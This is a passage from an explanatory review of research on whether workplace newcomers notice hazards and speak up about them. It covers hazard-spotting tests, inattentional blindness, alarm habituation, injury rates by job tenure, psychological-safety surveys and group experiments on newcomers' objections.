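These comparisons mix up knowing the trade with being used to a particular place. Bahn (2013), in *Mining workers ability to identify hazards using a picture survey*, came closer to separating them by testing 54 new hires at an Australian underground mining contractor. At the end of a one-day safety induction, they looked at six pictures of the firm's worksites, each with ten hazards on the scoring list. People who had never worked in mining found an average of 3.6 hazards per picture, and those with six to ten years in the industry found 5.6. Those with 11 years or more averaged 4.6, but there were only three of them. Among the newcomers to mining, one found 4 of the 60 hazards and another found all 60.

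Everybody in Bahn's study was new to the firm, so the scores suggest that an experienced hire has a considerable advantage over a first-time miner. The restaurant inspectors who reported so much on a first visit were also experts who were new to the place.

A novice with a lower score could still be useful if she found different hazards. Suppose two people search the same site, and whether one finds a hazard doesn't depend on whether the other does. With the scores from the quarry test, two experienced miners would together find 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 = 81% of the hazards, and an experienced and an inexperienced miner would find 1 − 0.44 × 0.50 = 78%. The mixed pair does better only if the novice finds more of what the veteran misses than a second veteran would.

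Eiter and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the types of hazards they missed. On average, participants spotted about 80% of the hazards involving machinery, hand tools and hoisting, but fewer than half of the fire and electrical hazards. However, some categories contained only one or two hazards, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

### What experts overlook

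People concentrating on one task often fail to notice something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known experiment by Drew and colleagues (2013). Twenty-four radiologists looked through five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty radiologists (83%) missed it, and more than half of those had looked straight at it.

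Drew's team gave the same task to 25 people with no medical training. All 25 missed the gorilla, and they were worse than the radiologists at finding nodules. The experiment shows that almost anyone searching for one thing can miss another, and it gives no reason to think that an outsider would have done better. Hults and colleagues point out that only four of the 49 participants noticed the gorilla, too few to show whether expertise helped.

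Other experiments have found differences in both directions. The table combines results that Hults and colleagues report with results from *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) and *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023).

| Main task | Unexpected item | Novices who noticed | Experts who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching lung scans | Picture of a gorilla | 0 of 25 | 4 of 24 |
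| Simulated traffic stop by police | Pistol on the dashboard | 42 of 100 | 50 of 75 |
| Watching a film of an operation | Patient's head moving | 38 of 46 | 13 of 31 |
| Matching fingerprints | Small gorilla near the edge | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Matching fingerprints | Large gorilla formed by thickened ridges | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The large fingerprint gorilla is the most useful case for understanding fresh eyes. Fingerprint analysts learn to ignore thick ridges, which often mean only that someone pressed harder, and Robson and Tangen hid the gorilla in this kind of detail. The analysts noticed it less often than the novices, even though they spent about twice as long on the prints with a gorilla. They also judged 93% of pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the novices, so Robson and Tangen regard missing the gorilla as a likely sign of skill. A veteran on a building site has also learned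 which irregularities don't matter, and will usually be right about them. However, the difference in noticing the gorilla was significant only when the count included people who mentioned it when asked afterwards, and not among those who brought it up during the task.

The novices who watched the film of an operation were medical students, and the experts were anaesthetists. The researchers asked both groups to report anything abnormal, so an anaesthetist who saw the head move but thought it unimportant would count as having missed it. The students may have been less selective about what they reported.

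Overall, expertise seems to make little difference to whether people notice something unexpected. Ekelund and colleagues pooled 14 samples with 1,153 people and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected item. Experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times those of novices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 2.28, so either group could have the advantage. Experts did no better when the item was relevant to their field.

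Ekelund and colleagues may have reversed the outcomes for one of these samples. They count 26 of 40 nurses as having noticed the signs that a simulated patient was deteriorating, with the newer nurses doing much better. Hults and colleagues count 26 of the 40 as having missed them. If Ekelund and colleagues did reverse the outcomes, the newer nurses did worse and the pooled result should favour experts more strongly.

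Hults and colleagues suggest an additional review by someone with different expectations or a different goal. That person doesn't have to be new. In another study they describe, 33 of 50 radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass on the same scan, and years of experience did not predict who missed it. A colleague looking for breast masses would probably have seen it, however long she had worked there.

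### Getting used to alarms and risks

Habituation develops with repetition, unlike the failure to notice a gorilla on a scan, which can happen at first viewing. In *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment*, Kim, Anderson and Ahn studied habituation using a virtual road-works site. Construction vehicles repeatedly passed close to participants, sounding their alarms, while the researchers recorded how often people turned to check. Participants became less watchful fairly quickly, and a simulated accident made them more careful again. If a newcomer can stop checking for vehicles within a single session, newcomers may not stay alert for long to any hazard that loud and frequent.

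In *Measuring Habituation to Auditory Warnings Using Behavioral and Physiological Data* (2024), people also took longer to respond to construction warnings as the warnings were repeated.

More recent work from Namgyun Kim's laboratory compares veterans with outsiders more directly. San Saba News reports in *Can virtual reality and AI help construction workers avoid accidents?* that the researchers measured electrical activity in the brains of construction workers and of people with no construction experience. The workers still detected alarms at a basic sensory level. In ASME's *Immersive Tech on the Alert*, Kim says that repeated exposure appears to reduce the attention workers give to alarms "even though they continue to hear them". Louder alarms might therefore do little to help.

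Repetition can also change how a danger feels. *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* describes an experiment in which people walked along a plank on a virtual high-rise building. They took small risks at first and larger ones later, while feeling less anxious and less excited each time. The people whose feelings faded fastest increased their risks the most. This correlation does not prove that fading anxiety made them bolder, but they still knew they were on a plank. Veterans may likewise know about a hazard but no longer feel any urgency about it. If so, a newcomer's alarm could be useful even when she points out a hazard they already know about.

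Ignoring a repeated alarm is often sensible, because most reversing vehicles are not about to hit anyone. These experiments show that attention falls, but not how much attention a worker should give.

### Injuries in the first months

New workers get hurt more often, though estimates of the difference vary widely. In *Job tenure and work injuries* (2013), Bena, Giraudo and colleagues followed 58,271 Italian men in manual jobs and apprenticeships between 1998 and 2003. The men had 10.2 injuries per 100 person-years of work in their first six months in a job, compared with 7.2 after two years.

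The researchers adjusted for industry, firm size, region, country and year of birth, and previous experience in the same industry. After these adjustments, the risk in the first six months was 41% higher than after two years for workers under about 30, 32% higher for those in their thirties and 22% higher for those over 40. Adjusting for industry doesn't fully account for the type of job, since a roofer and a bricklayer both work in construction.

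Canadian figures show a larger gap, partly because they isolate the first month. The Institute for Work & Health's *"Newness" and the risk of occupational injury* describes Curtis Breslin and Peter Smith's analysis of Ontario compensation claims for 2000. People in their first month on a job made four times as many claims for injuries that kept them off work as those who had been there over a year. The analysis controlled for age, gender, whether the industry produced goods or services, and whether the work was manual. A follow-up covering 1999 to 2008, reported in the institute's *Study finds persistence of higher injury risk for new workers* (2012), found more than three times the risk in the first month. That risk was highest for workers over 45, so youth does not explain the pattern.

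The Institute for Work & Health's *Review confirms prevention system's message about injury risks and new workers* (2019) summarizes six studies of sudden injuries during the first year in a job or firm. Four found a significantly higher risk and two did not.

All these estimates are far below what HSE's statement about the first six months at work would imply. If workers were as likely to have an accident in those six months as in the rest of a 40-year career, the first six months would be about 79 times as dangerous as an average six-month period after that.

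Even a precise injury rate would not measure what newcomers notice about other people's habits, because people also get hurt by dangers they have seen. New workers may also get the more dangerous tasks, and Breslin says that researchers do not understand well how much danger new workers are exposed to.

Veterans, meanwhile, can avoid an injury without noticing the hazard. In the stockroom with the blocked fire exit, long-serving staff walk around the boxes automatically, while the new employee trips over them. Her fall counts towards the injury rate for new workers, but she may be the only person who asks why the boxes are there. In a fire, the blocked exit would endanger newcomers and veterans alike.

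### Known hazards and local habits

Recognizing a known type of hazard takes training, and Bahn's results suggest that a day's induction is not enough. The kind of training matters too. Eiter and colleagues cite a study in which miners found fewer hazards after training with close-up pictures than after training with pictures that also showed the surroundings.

These tests rarely measure the separate task of questioning a familiar local practice. In the quarry test, researchers chose the hazards using accident records and advice from former inspectors and safety professionals. This method is sensible, but it may leave out a practice that the whole trade accepts. A novice who objected to that practice would get no credit and might even seem to have made a mistake.

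Veterans also had an unusual advantage in these tests because they were told to look for hazards. A miner who spots an obstructed fire extinguisher in a picture might walk past one every day at his own site. In most of the tests the scene was also new to the veterans, and they could point out a hazard without offending colleagues or having to justify earlier decisions.

A still picture shows little of what people normally do. It can show boxes in front of an exit, but not that they have been there for months or that everyone has stopped asking about them. The emergency doctor at Stafford asked why colleagues ignored national guidance on head injuries, a practice that no photograph of the department would have revealed.

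A better test would use each worker's own site. Newcomers and veterans would separately list anything there that seemed dangerous or hard to justify, and outside specialists would judge the entries without knowing who wrote them. Repeating the test with the same newcomers after three months and a year would show how quickly they stopped listing things that were still there. Researchers would also need to ask workers privately what they had noticed but left off, because a shorter list could mean that a worker had stopped noticing or had learned to keep quiet.

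## Surveys: how willingness to speak changes after joining

Surveys seem to conflict on whether people become more or less willing to speak up after joining. Health workers in their first year feel safer speaking up than longer-serving colleagues do, and the feeling fades as they stay. But a separate study that followed new employees for about eight months found that they raised problems least often at the start.

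### A feeling of safety that fades

Most research on psychological safety has surveyed people only once and assumed that the feeling grows as they get to know their colleagues. In *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson (2025) used repeated surveys to see how psychological safety changes over a person's time in a team. Their data came from more than 10,000 American health workers and, according to CIPD, a professional body for human resources staff, covered 2017 to 2021.

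People in their first year reported higher psychological safety than longer-serving colleagues, but lost this advantage as they stayed. Bransby and colleagues think newcomers get a grace period. Nobody expects a new nurse to know the ward's routines, so she can ask about them or admit confusion with little risk. A year or two later, her colleagues assume she is competent, and the same question may embarrass her.

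Edmondson's earlier work implies that newcomers have to guess how safe it is to speak up in a team, and the new findings suggest that their guesses are too optimistic on average.

The loss was smaller in departments where people generally felt safe. The longer someone had worked there, the less the department mattered and the more individual differences did. This may be because long-serving employees have their own history with their boss, which a better atmosphere can't easily undo. Edmondson, Kerrissey and Bransby suggest in a summary for Harvard that investing in psychological safety might especially benefit new employees.

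What these scores mean depends on the questions. Two of the same researchers worked on a study of a large health system in the American Midwest, Bahadurzada, Edmondson and Kerrissey (2024), in *Psychological Safety as an Enduring Resource Amid Constraints*. It measured psychological safety with four statements, which staff rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the results for 2019:

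| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| I can report patient safety mistakes without fear of punishment | 90% | 4.42 |
| I feel free to raise workplace safety concerns | 89% | 4.36 |
| Caregivers speak up about things that may harm patient care | 88% | 4.32 |
| Caregivers feel free to question people with more authority | 58% | 3.55 |

Almost everyone felt able to report a mistake, but far fewer thought that staff could question their superiors. A newcomer who objects to an established practice is often questioning her superiors. Two of the statements are also about caregivers in general, whom a newcomer has hardly had time to observe, so a high score from her may partly reflect how little she has seen.

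With averages this high, scores can decline without people becoming afraid. Someone whose score drops from 4.5 to 4.1 has moved from midway between "agree" and "strongly agree" to about "agree".

Departures and the pandemic could also distort the trend. People who feel unsafe may leave, which would make the remaining veterans look more content than everyone who started with them. In the Midwestern data, people who felt less safe were less inclined to stay, and about half of those who said in 2019 that they would leave did not answer the next survey. If the same happened among the workers Bransby and colleagues studied, the true decline could be larger than the measured one. The pandemic could instead have exaggerated the decline, because anyone hired in 2018 or 2019 went through it while their tenure was growing. But in the Midwestern system, average psychological safety fell only from 4.15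 to 4.11 between 2019 and 2021, and comparing new and long-serving staff in the same year avoids this problem.

German doctors show a similar but weak pattern. *Psychological safety, job satisfaction, and the intention to leave* (Etti, Weigl and Gambashidze, 2025) surveyed 432 doctors training in a specialty. Those who had been with their employer longer felt slightly less safe with their team leader (a correlation of −0.12) and with the team as a whole (−0.14), but there was no significant difference in how safe they felt with individual colleagues. Tenure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in either case. The researchers had not expected a decline, since experience normally brings more independence. They suggest that doctors feel growing pressure to know the answers.

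This survey questioned doctors only once, and fewer than 2% of those invited completed it. Nearly half of those who did were so unhappy with the atmosphere at work that they were thinking of resigning or had already done so. The survey therefore adds only modest support.

Not every newcomer gets a grace period. In *Expatriate Nurses' Experiences of Psychological Safety and Cultural Adaptation*, foreign nurses at three hospitals in Riyadh said that asking for help, admitting errors and speaking up harmed their relationships. Trained mentors and supportive senior colleagues reduced that harm. Nurses who felt safe described learning by asking questions and trying things instead of watching quietly.

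### What newcomers report saying

A person can feel safe without ever raising a concern. In *Exploring Newcomer Voice and Silence Dynamics*, Reissner, Guenter and de Jong (2024) asked newcomers about their behaviour instead. They surveyed 198 people four times during their first seven to eight months in a job and separately tracked suggestions for improvement (promotive voice), warnings about problems (prohibitive voice) and silence.

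Promotive voice stayed level. The researchers confirmed this with an equivalence test, which checks whether any change is too small to matter. An ordinary test may find no change simply because the sample is too small. Prohibitive voice rose steadily. Silence did not change, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

The rise in prohibitive voice may partly reflect a growing ability to recognize problems, because newcomers gave more warnings while their silence stayed the same. If they were only becoming braver about the problems they had seen in their first week, they should have been withholding less by the eighth month. For example, a newcomer who raises one problem and withholds four in her first month, then raises four and withholds four in her eighth, has gone from knowing about five problems to knowing about eight. The example is only a rough guide, because surveys of this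 kind use rating scales instead of counting concerns, and silence includes withheld ideas as well as withheld warnings.

The study also measured how well socialized each newcomer was. An earlier conference version, *How Voice and Silence Develop in Newcomers*, describes this as how well newcomers understand and adjust to the organization's norms, goals and values. Better-socialized newcomers made more suggestions throughout, but their prohibitive voice rose more slowly. Reissner and colleagues think these newcomers had learned how risky it is to challenge the organization, while the others still underestimated the risk. They warn that training people to fit in socially may stop them from saying what is wrong.

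In March's model, socialization removes a newcomer's disagreement by changing what she believes. If Reissner and colleagues are right, people may also keep their beliefs but stop expressing them. This matters in practice because a manager can still learn an unspoken belief by asking. But the survey can't distinguish changed beliefs from unspoken ones, because it measured what people said, not what they noticed. A well-socialized newcomer may report fewer problems because a colleague has explained some of them away, or because she no longer sees them.

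These results come from one fairly small study. Only 89 of the 198 participants remained by the fourth survey, and those who dropped out may have had different experiences. They belonged to an online panel and did not share a workplace, so nobody could check participants' answers against what their colleagues had heard. Someone who thinks she raised a problem may have hinted at it so gently that no one noticed.

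A study of 221 young employees in Beijing seems to show the opposite. *Institutionalized socialization tactics as predictors of voice behavior among new employees* (2017) found that employees who had a more structured induction spoke up more. But it reports on voice as a whole, and Reissner and colleagues also found that better-socialized newcomers made more suggestions. A good induction could increase suggestions while slowing the growth of warnings, and a single measure of voice would not show the difference.

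Slower growth in warnings might also be worth accepting if listeners took the warnings more seriously. *When newcomer voice is (not) endorsed* (Reissner, Guenter and De Jong, 2025) examines how socialization affects whether newcomers win endorsement when they speak up. As a hypothetical example, if a newcomer raises 30% of the problems she notices and listeners act on 30% of those, 9% of all the problems she notices get fixed. If socialization led her to raise only 20% but listeners acted on 50% of those, 10% would get fixed. If listeners acted on only 40%, 8% would get fixed, and the induction would have done slight harm.

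An organization's culture may matter as well. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *How organizational cultures shape social cognition for newcomer voices*, ran two surveys and two experiments on how observers judge newcomers who speak up. Newcomers who challenged the way things were done gained a stronger reputation for competence in organizations with an individualistic culture.

### Why people keep concerns to themselves

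For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also part-time business students in an American city. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at some point felt unable to tell a superior about an issue they thought was important. Only about half were generally comfortable raising concerns. The most common topic they avoided was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, followed by problems with how the organization worked.

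The interviewees gave these reasons, and most gave more than one:

| Reason for staying silent | People (out of 40) |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 13 |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 12 |
| Hierarchy or an unsupportive culture | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
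| Concern about harming or embarrassing someone else | 8 |
| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 8 |

The first category is the most relevant to newcomers. A woman at a financial firm explained her silence by saying, "I was new, learning my job as well as how things go". Milliken and colleagues treat inexperience as a background condition that strengthens the other reasons for silence. People with little standing expect worse consequences and doubt that anyone will take them seriously.

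Newcomers can also have less obvious reasons to keep quiet. One man did so because speaking up would have made his predecessor, who was still around and close to retirement, look bad. Anyone who takes over a job and finds something wrong with it may have the same problem.

Being labelled a troublemaker can also do an employee lasting damage. Colleagues may trust her less and stop cooperating, which makes her job harder, and they may then hear her next question as another attempt to cause trouble. A long-serving employee has a reputation that can offset one awkward remark, but a newcomer's first complaint may be most of what people know about her.

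Employees also learned silence from one another. Of the 34 who had withheld something, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same issue and were uncomfortable raising it. Some had spoken up and regretted it, while others had only seen or heard about what happened to someone else. One woman decided not to raise an issue after learning that her boss had told a colleague to expect nothing more. This form of socialization offers one explanation for why Bransby and colleagues found that psychological safety declines, since people have more chances to see a coworker's concern badly received the longer they stay in a job.

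The respondents were a small group from business classes who worked mostly in offices, so the percentages don't apply to factories or hospitals. They had all been in their jobs for at least six months, and for four years on average, so those who talked about being new were looking back on it.

People also bring rules about speaking up with them from earlier jobs. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used four studies to examine what they call implicit voice theories, meaning beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate that people take for granted. Interviews at a large corporation suggested that such beliefs held employees back even from making suggestions meant to help the company. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog post about the research, lists five of these beliefs and reports that they helped to explain silence beyond what other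 factors already explained. The new employee who sees boxes blocking the fire exit might apply them like this:

- **The boss identifies with the current way of doing things.** The manager probably chose where the boxes go, so a comment about them will sound like a comment about him.
- **You need solid data or a solution.** She shouldn't mention the boxes until she can say where else they could go.
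- **Don't go over the boss's head.** If the manager does nothing, she can't tell the regional safety officer.
- **Don't embarrass the boss.** She can't bring it up at the morning meeting, where other people would hear.
- **Speaking up harms your career.** She is still on probation, so it's better to wait.

*Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) describes these beliefs as something people internalize from dealing with authority over time. A school-leaver may have learned them from teachers, and an experienced hire from a previous boss. Newcomers can therefore see the workplace with fresh eyes but already be in the habit of keeping quiet. Reissner and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is why silence did not change during the first eight months.

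The beliefs may also keep people silent without making them afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness". Such a person could truthfully say on a survey that she isn't afraid of punishment and still not mention the exit, because it doesn't seem to be her place.

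Some of these rules are true in some workplaces. Stephen Bolsin's account of his experience at Bristol supports two of them, the need for data and the danger of going over someone's head. But when people take a rule for granted, they apply it everywhere, so a newcomer whose last manager hated criticism may never find out that her new one welcomes it.

In an experiment and two surveys, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that people who felt powerless were also more likely to withhold concerns and suggestions (NYU Stern, *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*). The effect was weaker when people saw their supervisor as open. Newcomers usually have little power, though a consultant or a new executive may have plenty.

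### How people can feel safe and still say little

Bransby's and Reissner's findings conflict less than they first appear to. Bransby and colleagues compare first-year staff with longer-serving staff, whereas Reissner's study ended before anyone had completed a year. Psychological safety could stay high for most of the first year, while newcomers gradually raise more problems, and decline only after that. Nobody has shown that psychological safety and how often people raise problems move in opposite directions in the same people at the same time.

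The two studies also covered different workers. Hospitals tell staff to report errors and often give them a form for it, so a new nurse may know from her first day how to raise a safety concern. Participants in an online panel could work in places with no such system.

The grace period may also protect some kinds of speech more than others. A newcomer can ask how something works or admit a mistake because people expect this from a beginner. But telling experienced colleagues that their practice is dangerous implies that she knows better than they do. She could say in a survey that she feels safe speaking up, with questions and mistakes in mind, and still avoid challenging her colleagues.

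Even where she feels safe, she may not be sure that there is anything to report. Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent to weighing up expected benefits and costs, and a simple version shows how a person can feel less safe and yet speak more. Suppose the newcomer mentions the boxes if

c × h × b > t × d,

where c is how confident she is that they are a real problem, h is the chance that someone will act if they are, and b is the value of getting the exit cleared. On the other side, t is the chance that speaking will get her into trouble and d is how bad that would be. With invented numbers, let h = 0.4, b = 10 and d = 5 throughout.

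| | Confidence (c) | Chance of trouble (t) | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Stays silent |
| Eighth month | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | Speaks |

By the eighth month she thinks trouble is more likely, so her psychological safety has fallen. She speaks anyway because she is now sure that the exit shouldn't be blocked. If she had also learned that managers ignore such concerns, lowering h to 0.2, the expected benefit would be 1.6 and she would stay silent. This agrees with Sherf and colleagues' earlier finding that speaking up depends more on whether people expect to make a difference than on whether they feel safe.

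Milliken and colleagues warn that a calculation like this leaves out emotion. Fear can bring bad examples to mind and make trouble seem more likely than it is.

The example also assumes that she still notices the boxes in the eighth month, when she may well have stopped seeing them. Newcomers may become confident enough to report a problem only after they have got used to it. An organization could avoid some of this by asking new people in their first weeks to write down anything that puzzles them. Somebody who knows the work better could then decide whether each item was a hazard. Asking also gives permission to newcomers who stay quiet because speaking up seems out of place.

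In Halvorsen's *Years together don't make speaking up easier* (2026), the Norwegian researcher Bård Fyhn says that psychological safety depends on how a team uses its time together, not on the amount of time. He and his colleagues found that people in psychologically safe teams invited different opinions and made an effort to include everyone, however long they had worked together.

### Whether newcomers really speak up less

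These surveys do not establish that newcomers rarely speak up. Reissner and colleagues showed that people reported raising fewer problems at the start of a job than several months later. They did not compare newcomers with veterans in the same workplace, so the rate that rose over eight months could have started above or below the veterans' rate. Bransby and colleagues did compare the two groups, but they measured how safe people felt, and newcomers felt safer. Kee points out in *Will They Hear Me?* that researchers know much less about how newcomers use voice in their early days than about voice among employees in general.

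Silence is also common among people who are no longer new. Nearly all the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had withheld something important, although they had been in their jobs for four years on average. The researchers thought older and longer-serving employees might be more comfortable speaking up, but also cited an earlier suggestion that older people may be less willing to express minority opinions because they have more to lose.

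Even with a proper comparison group, the number of concerns people raise would not show whether their willingness to speak had changed, because it also depends on how many problems they notice. A newcomer who raises two problems a month may be reporting everything she has noticed, while a veteran who raises four may be keeping ten to himself. None of these surveys measured the share of noticed hazards that people raised.

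The evidence reasonably supports the narrower claim that newcomers often hold back warnings at first because they are unsure of their judgement and their standing. Some of that caution may be justified, since in experiments people took the same criticism worse when it came from a newcomer.

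## Experiments: how groups receive a newcomer's objection

Experiments have found that people think less of the same criticism when it seems to come from a newcomer, and that groups often fail to use facts that only a newcomer knows. But outsiders have also improved group decisions without supplying any of the ideas, and groups sometimes adopt a newcomer's better method. These experiments are evidence about how people listen to newcomers, but hardly any involved a real hazard, so they don't measure the effect on accidents.

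### Identical criticism from a newcomer and a veteran

The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues (2007) asked 187 health professionals to judge criticisms of the hospital where they worked. Some believed the critic had been there for three weeks, and others believed it was 18 years. According to PsyBlog's *How Newcomers Can Influence Established Groups*, the wording was the same, but those who thought the critic was a newcomer agreed with the criticism less, felt more negative about it and considered it less constructive.

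This could be a sensible reaction. Someone with 18 years' service has seen the hospital in good times and bad, while a person in her third week may have mistaken a temporary shortage for a permanent one, as Louis warned. The experiment did not test whether the criticism was true, so it can't show which group of readers judged it better.

Hornsey's team offered a different explanation, that people accept criticism more easily from someone who seems attached to the group. Long service suggests attachment, which a newcomer has had no time to show. To see whether newcomers could overcome this, the researchers showed 217 members of an online gaming community criticism of their favourite game. The critic was either a newcomer or an old-timer, and either embraced his former group or distanced himself from it. Newcomers again got a worse reception than old-timers, but both were received better when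 they distanced themselves from their former group. Rejecting a former group doesn't add to a critic's knowledge of the game, so the players can't have been judging critics on experience alone.

Earlier work on national criticism also suggests that experience is only part of the explanation. *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) found that Australians were more defensive when foreigners criticized Australia than when other Australians did, even if the foreigners had a lot of experience of the country. Inexperience did, however, count against Australian critics. A new employee could face both problems, because her colleagues know she has little experience there and may not yet regard her as one of them.

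Her other conduct may also affect how people hear her. In *Responses to within‐group criticism* (2007), participants were most sensitive to comments, critical or flattering, from members who had gone against the group's norms. In one of the two studies, past conduct made a difference only to participants who identified strongly with the group. A newcomer who doesn't know the norms may break several in her first week, and people may then take her warning about the fire exit as another breach.

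The advice to distance oneself from a former workplace is awkward for a newcomer with a safety concern, because her standard may come from that workplace. Stephen Bolsin judged Bristol's operations too long partly because he had seen shorter ones at the Brompton. If he had disparaged the Brompton to seem loyal to Bristol, he would have weakened his evidence. PsyBlog adds that criticizing an old group can itself look disloyal, and advises newcomers who want change to be cautious until they are well established. That may be good career advice, but by the time the new stockroom employee is well established, she may be as used to walking around the boxes as everybody else.

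The hospital experiment measured opinions, and nobody had to decide whether to fix anything. A manager can resent a complaint about a blocked exit and still clear the exit. Because the critics' lengths of service differed so greatly, the results also don't show whether newcomers' disadvantage lasts three months or three years.

### When only the newcomer has the key facts

Whether people agree with a criticism depends partly on taste, so researchers testing whether groups lose something by ignoring a newcomer need a task with a correct answer. They also need to control who has the information required to reach it. The hidden-profile task meets both needs. Researchers give some facts to everyone in a group and others to only one member, and the shared facts point to the wrong choice.

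Suppose three colleagues must choose between two storerooms. All three know that room A is larger, cheaper and closer to the loading bay, and that room B is drier. One of them also knows that room A's only emergency exit jams and its sprinklers don't work. The group will choose A if it considers only the facts all three share, even though the safety problems make B the better choice. They can choose B for the right reasons only if that colleague mentions the exit and sprinklers and the others give these problems enough weight.

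Groups are bad at using information that only some members have, even when nobody is new. An analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups with information split among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. One reason is that people prefer to talk about what they all know. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that this makes them look competent to one another, since listeners can confirm a fact they already have. Experts, leaders and others with high status have less need to impress anyone, and they bring up unshared information more often.

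This is discouraging for newcomers, who have a greater need to seem competent and whose most valuable information is by definition unshared. Sydney Phlegar, Kareena del Rosario, Oana Dumitru and Tessa West (2026) tested directly whether being new makes the problem worse, in an experiment published in the journal *Communications Psychology*. Silicon Canals describes how it worked:

1. Two strangers spent five minutes in a text chatroom discussing what makes a good airline pilot. A third person, the future newcomer, watched a nature video.
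2. All three received notes on four applicants for a pilot's job. The shared notes made Candidate C look the weakest.
3. One person, either an original member or the newcomer, also received information that made Candidate C clearly the best.
4. The three had ten minutes to discuss the applicants by typing and choose one.

Everyone had also taken a fake test of "person insight" and received a random score in either the 40th or the 80th percentile. One of the two original members always had the high score and the other the low one. The researchers reminded people of these scores before the group discussion, to see whether a newcomer with high status would do better.

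| Who had the key information | Teams that chose Candidate C |
|---|---|
| An original member | 28.7% |
| The newcomer | 15% |
| A member with a high score | 23.5% |
| A member with a low score | 16.0% |

The 370 teams in the analysis were about half as likely to choose correctly when the newcomer had the information. The statistical model's coefficient was −0.77 (95% credible interval −1.26 to −0.26). If these figures are on a log-odds scale, as the percentages suggest, the odds of a correct choice were 54% lower when the newcomer had the information (plausible range 23% to 72%).

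A team that picked one of the four applicants at random would be right 25% of the time. Teams in which the newcomer had the key facts did worse than that, because the shared notes had steered them away from the right choice. In a pilot test with 159 people, a person who had all the information preferred Candidate C 75% of the time. Teams chose correctly about 46 percentage points less often than that when an original member had the key facts, and another 14 points less often when the newcomer had them. Most of the loss therefore came from a weakness that groups have anyway.

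The five-minute chat that made the two original members a group also had them thinking about what a good pilot needs, which could have helped them explain why Candidate C was the best. The researchers didn't run any teams without the initial chat, so they can't separate the effect of belonging from the effect of this preparation. The two usually go together in real workplaces as well, since people who have been there longer also know more about what their colleagues consider important.

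High status did not clearly help. Teams did somewhat better when a high-scoring member had the information, but the credible interval for the coefficient, −0.07 to 0.98, includes zero. On the same reading, high status could have lowered the odds by 7% or multiplied them by 2.7, so the study does not rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers point out that people do not normally earn respect through a percentile from a made-up test, and that a chatroom removes the signals they use to display it. *Status Inertia and Member Replacement in Role-Differentiated Teams* (Bunderson, Van der Vegt and Sparrowe, 2014) argues that a new member can prompt a group to learn only if the group gives that person status. At Three Mile Island, Brian Mehler had much firmer status than a test score provides, because he arrived as a shift supervisor whose authority everyone in the room already accepted.

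The percentages also combine two of the three steps from noticing to action, because they don't separate newcomers who never typed the crucial facts from those who typed them and were ignored. Newcomers who had the key information reported more disagreement about the task than newcomers who didn't, which fits the idea that some of them tried to make a case and met resistance. They also echoed their partners' use of small words, such as articles and pronouns, about two percentage points less than other newcomers did. People tend to pick up each other's speech habits, and the researchers treat this echoing as a subtle sign of accommodation. But they did not report in the main paper whether echoing was related to the decision, and newcomers in general echoed others as much as the original members did.

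The researchers did not preregister the study by filing their predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. Preregistration prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that works, so the result needs repeating. They also dropped 73 of the 443 teams they recruited, some because a member typed nothing. This is reasonable in a study of discussion, but it excludes any team whose newcomer knew the answer and said nothing, which would be among the most important failures in a workplace.

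Other experiments are more encouraging for newcomers and marginal members. In *Who's Really Sharing*, socially isolated members of a group took part more in the discussion than well-connected members and put more emphasis on what only they knew. Others thought better of them for it, but thought less of well-connected members who did the same. Perhaps people expect an isolated person to bring something different and a friend to agree. However, the result is about how people judged the speaker, and a group can admire someone's contribution without changing its decision.

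In *Newcomers and the Innovative Group Process*, Hayashi (2023) ran two experiments with 231 psychology students. The other group members were computer-controlled conversational agents, so the researcher could control what each one said and when it joined. A different perspective changed the majority's view more when it came from a newcomer than when it came from a member who had been there from the start. This may be because a newcomer interrupts a discussion that has become stuck, while people have already learned to discount a member who has been disagreeing all along. The students were trying to solve a problem and had no established practice to defend, so they had less reason to resist than a crew whose practice a newcomer has just called dangerous.

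### Outsiders who help without supplying the answer

A newcomer can help a group even if she knows nothing the others don't. Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale (2009) studied groups of four drawn from American fraternities and sororities, which are student societies with strong loyalties. In each group, the newcomer belonged either to the same society as the other three or to a different one. Groups with a newcomer from a different society made better decisions, but they felt less confident and thought they had worked together less effectively. According to the abstract, as quoted by Silicon Canals, the gains "were not due to newcomers bringing new ideas to the group discussion".

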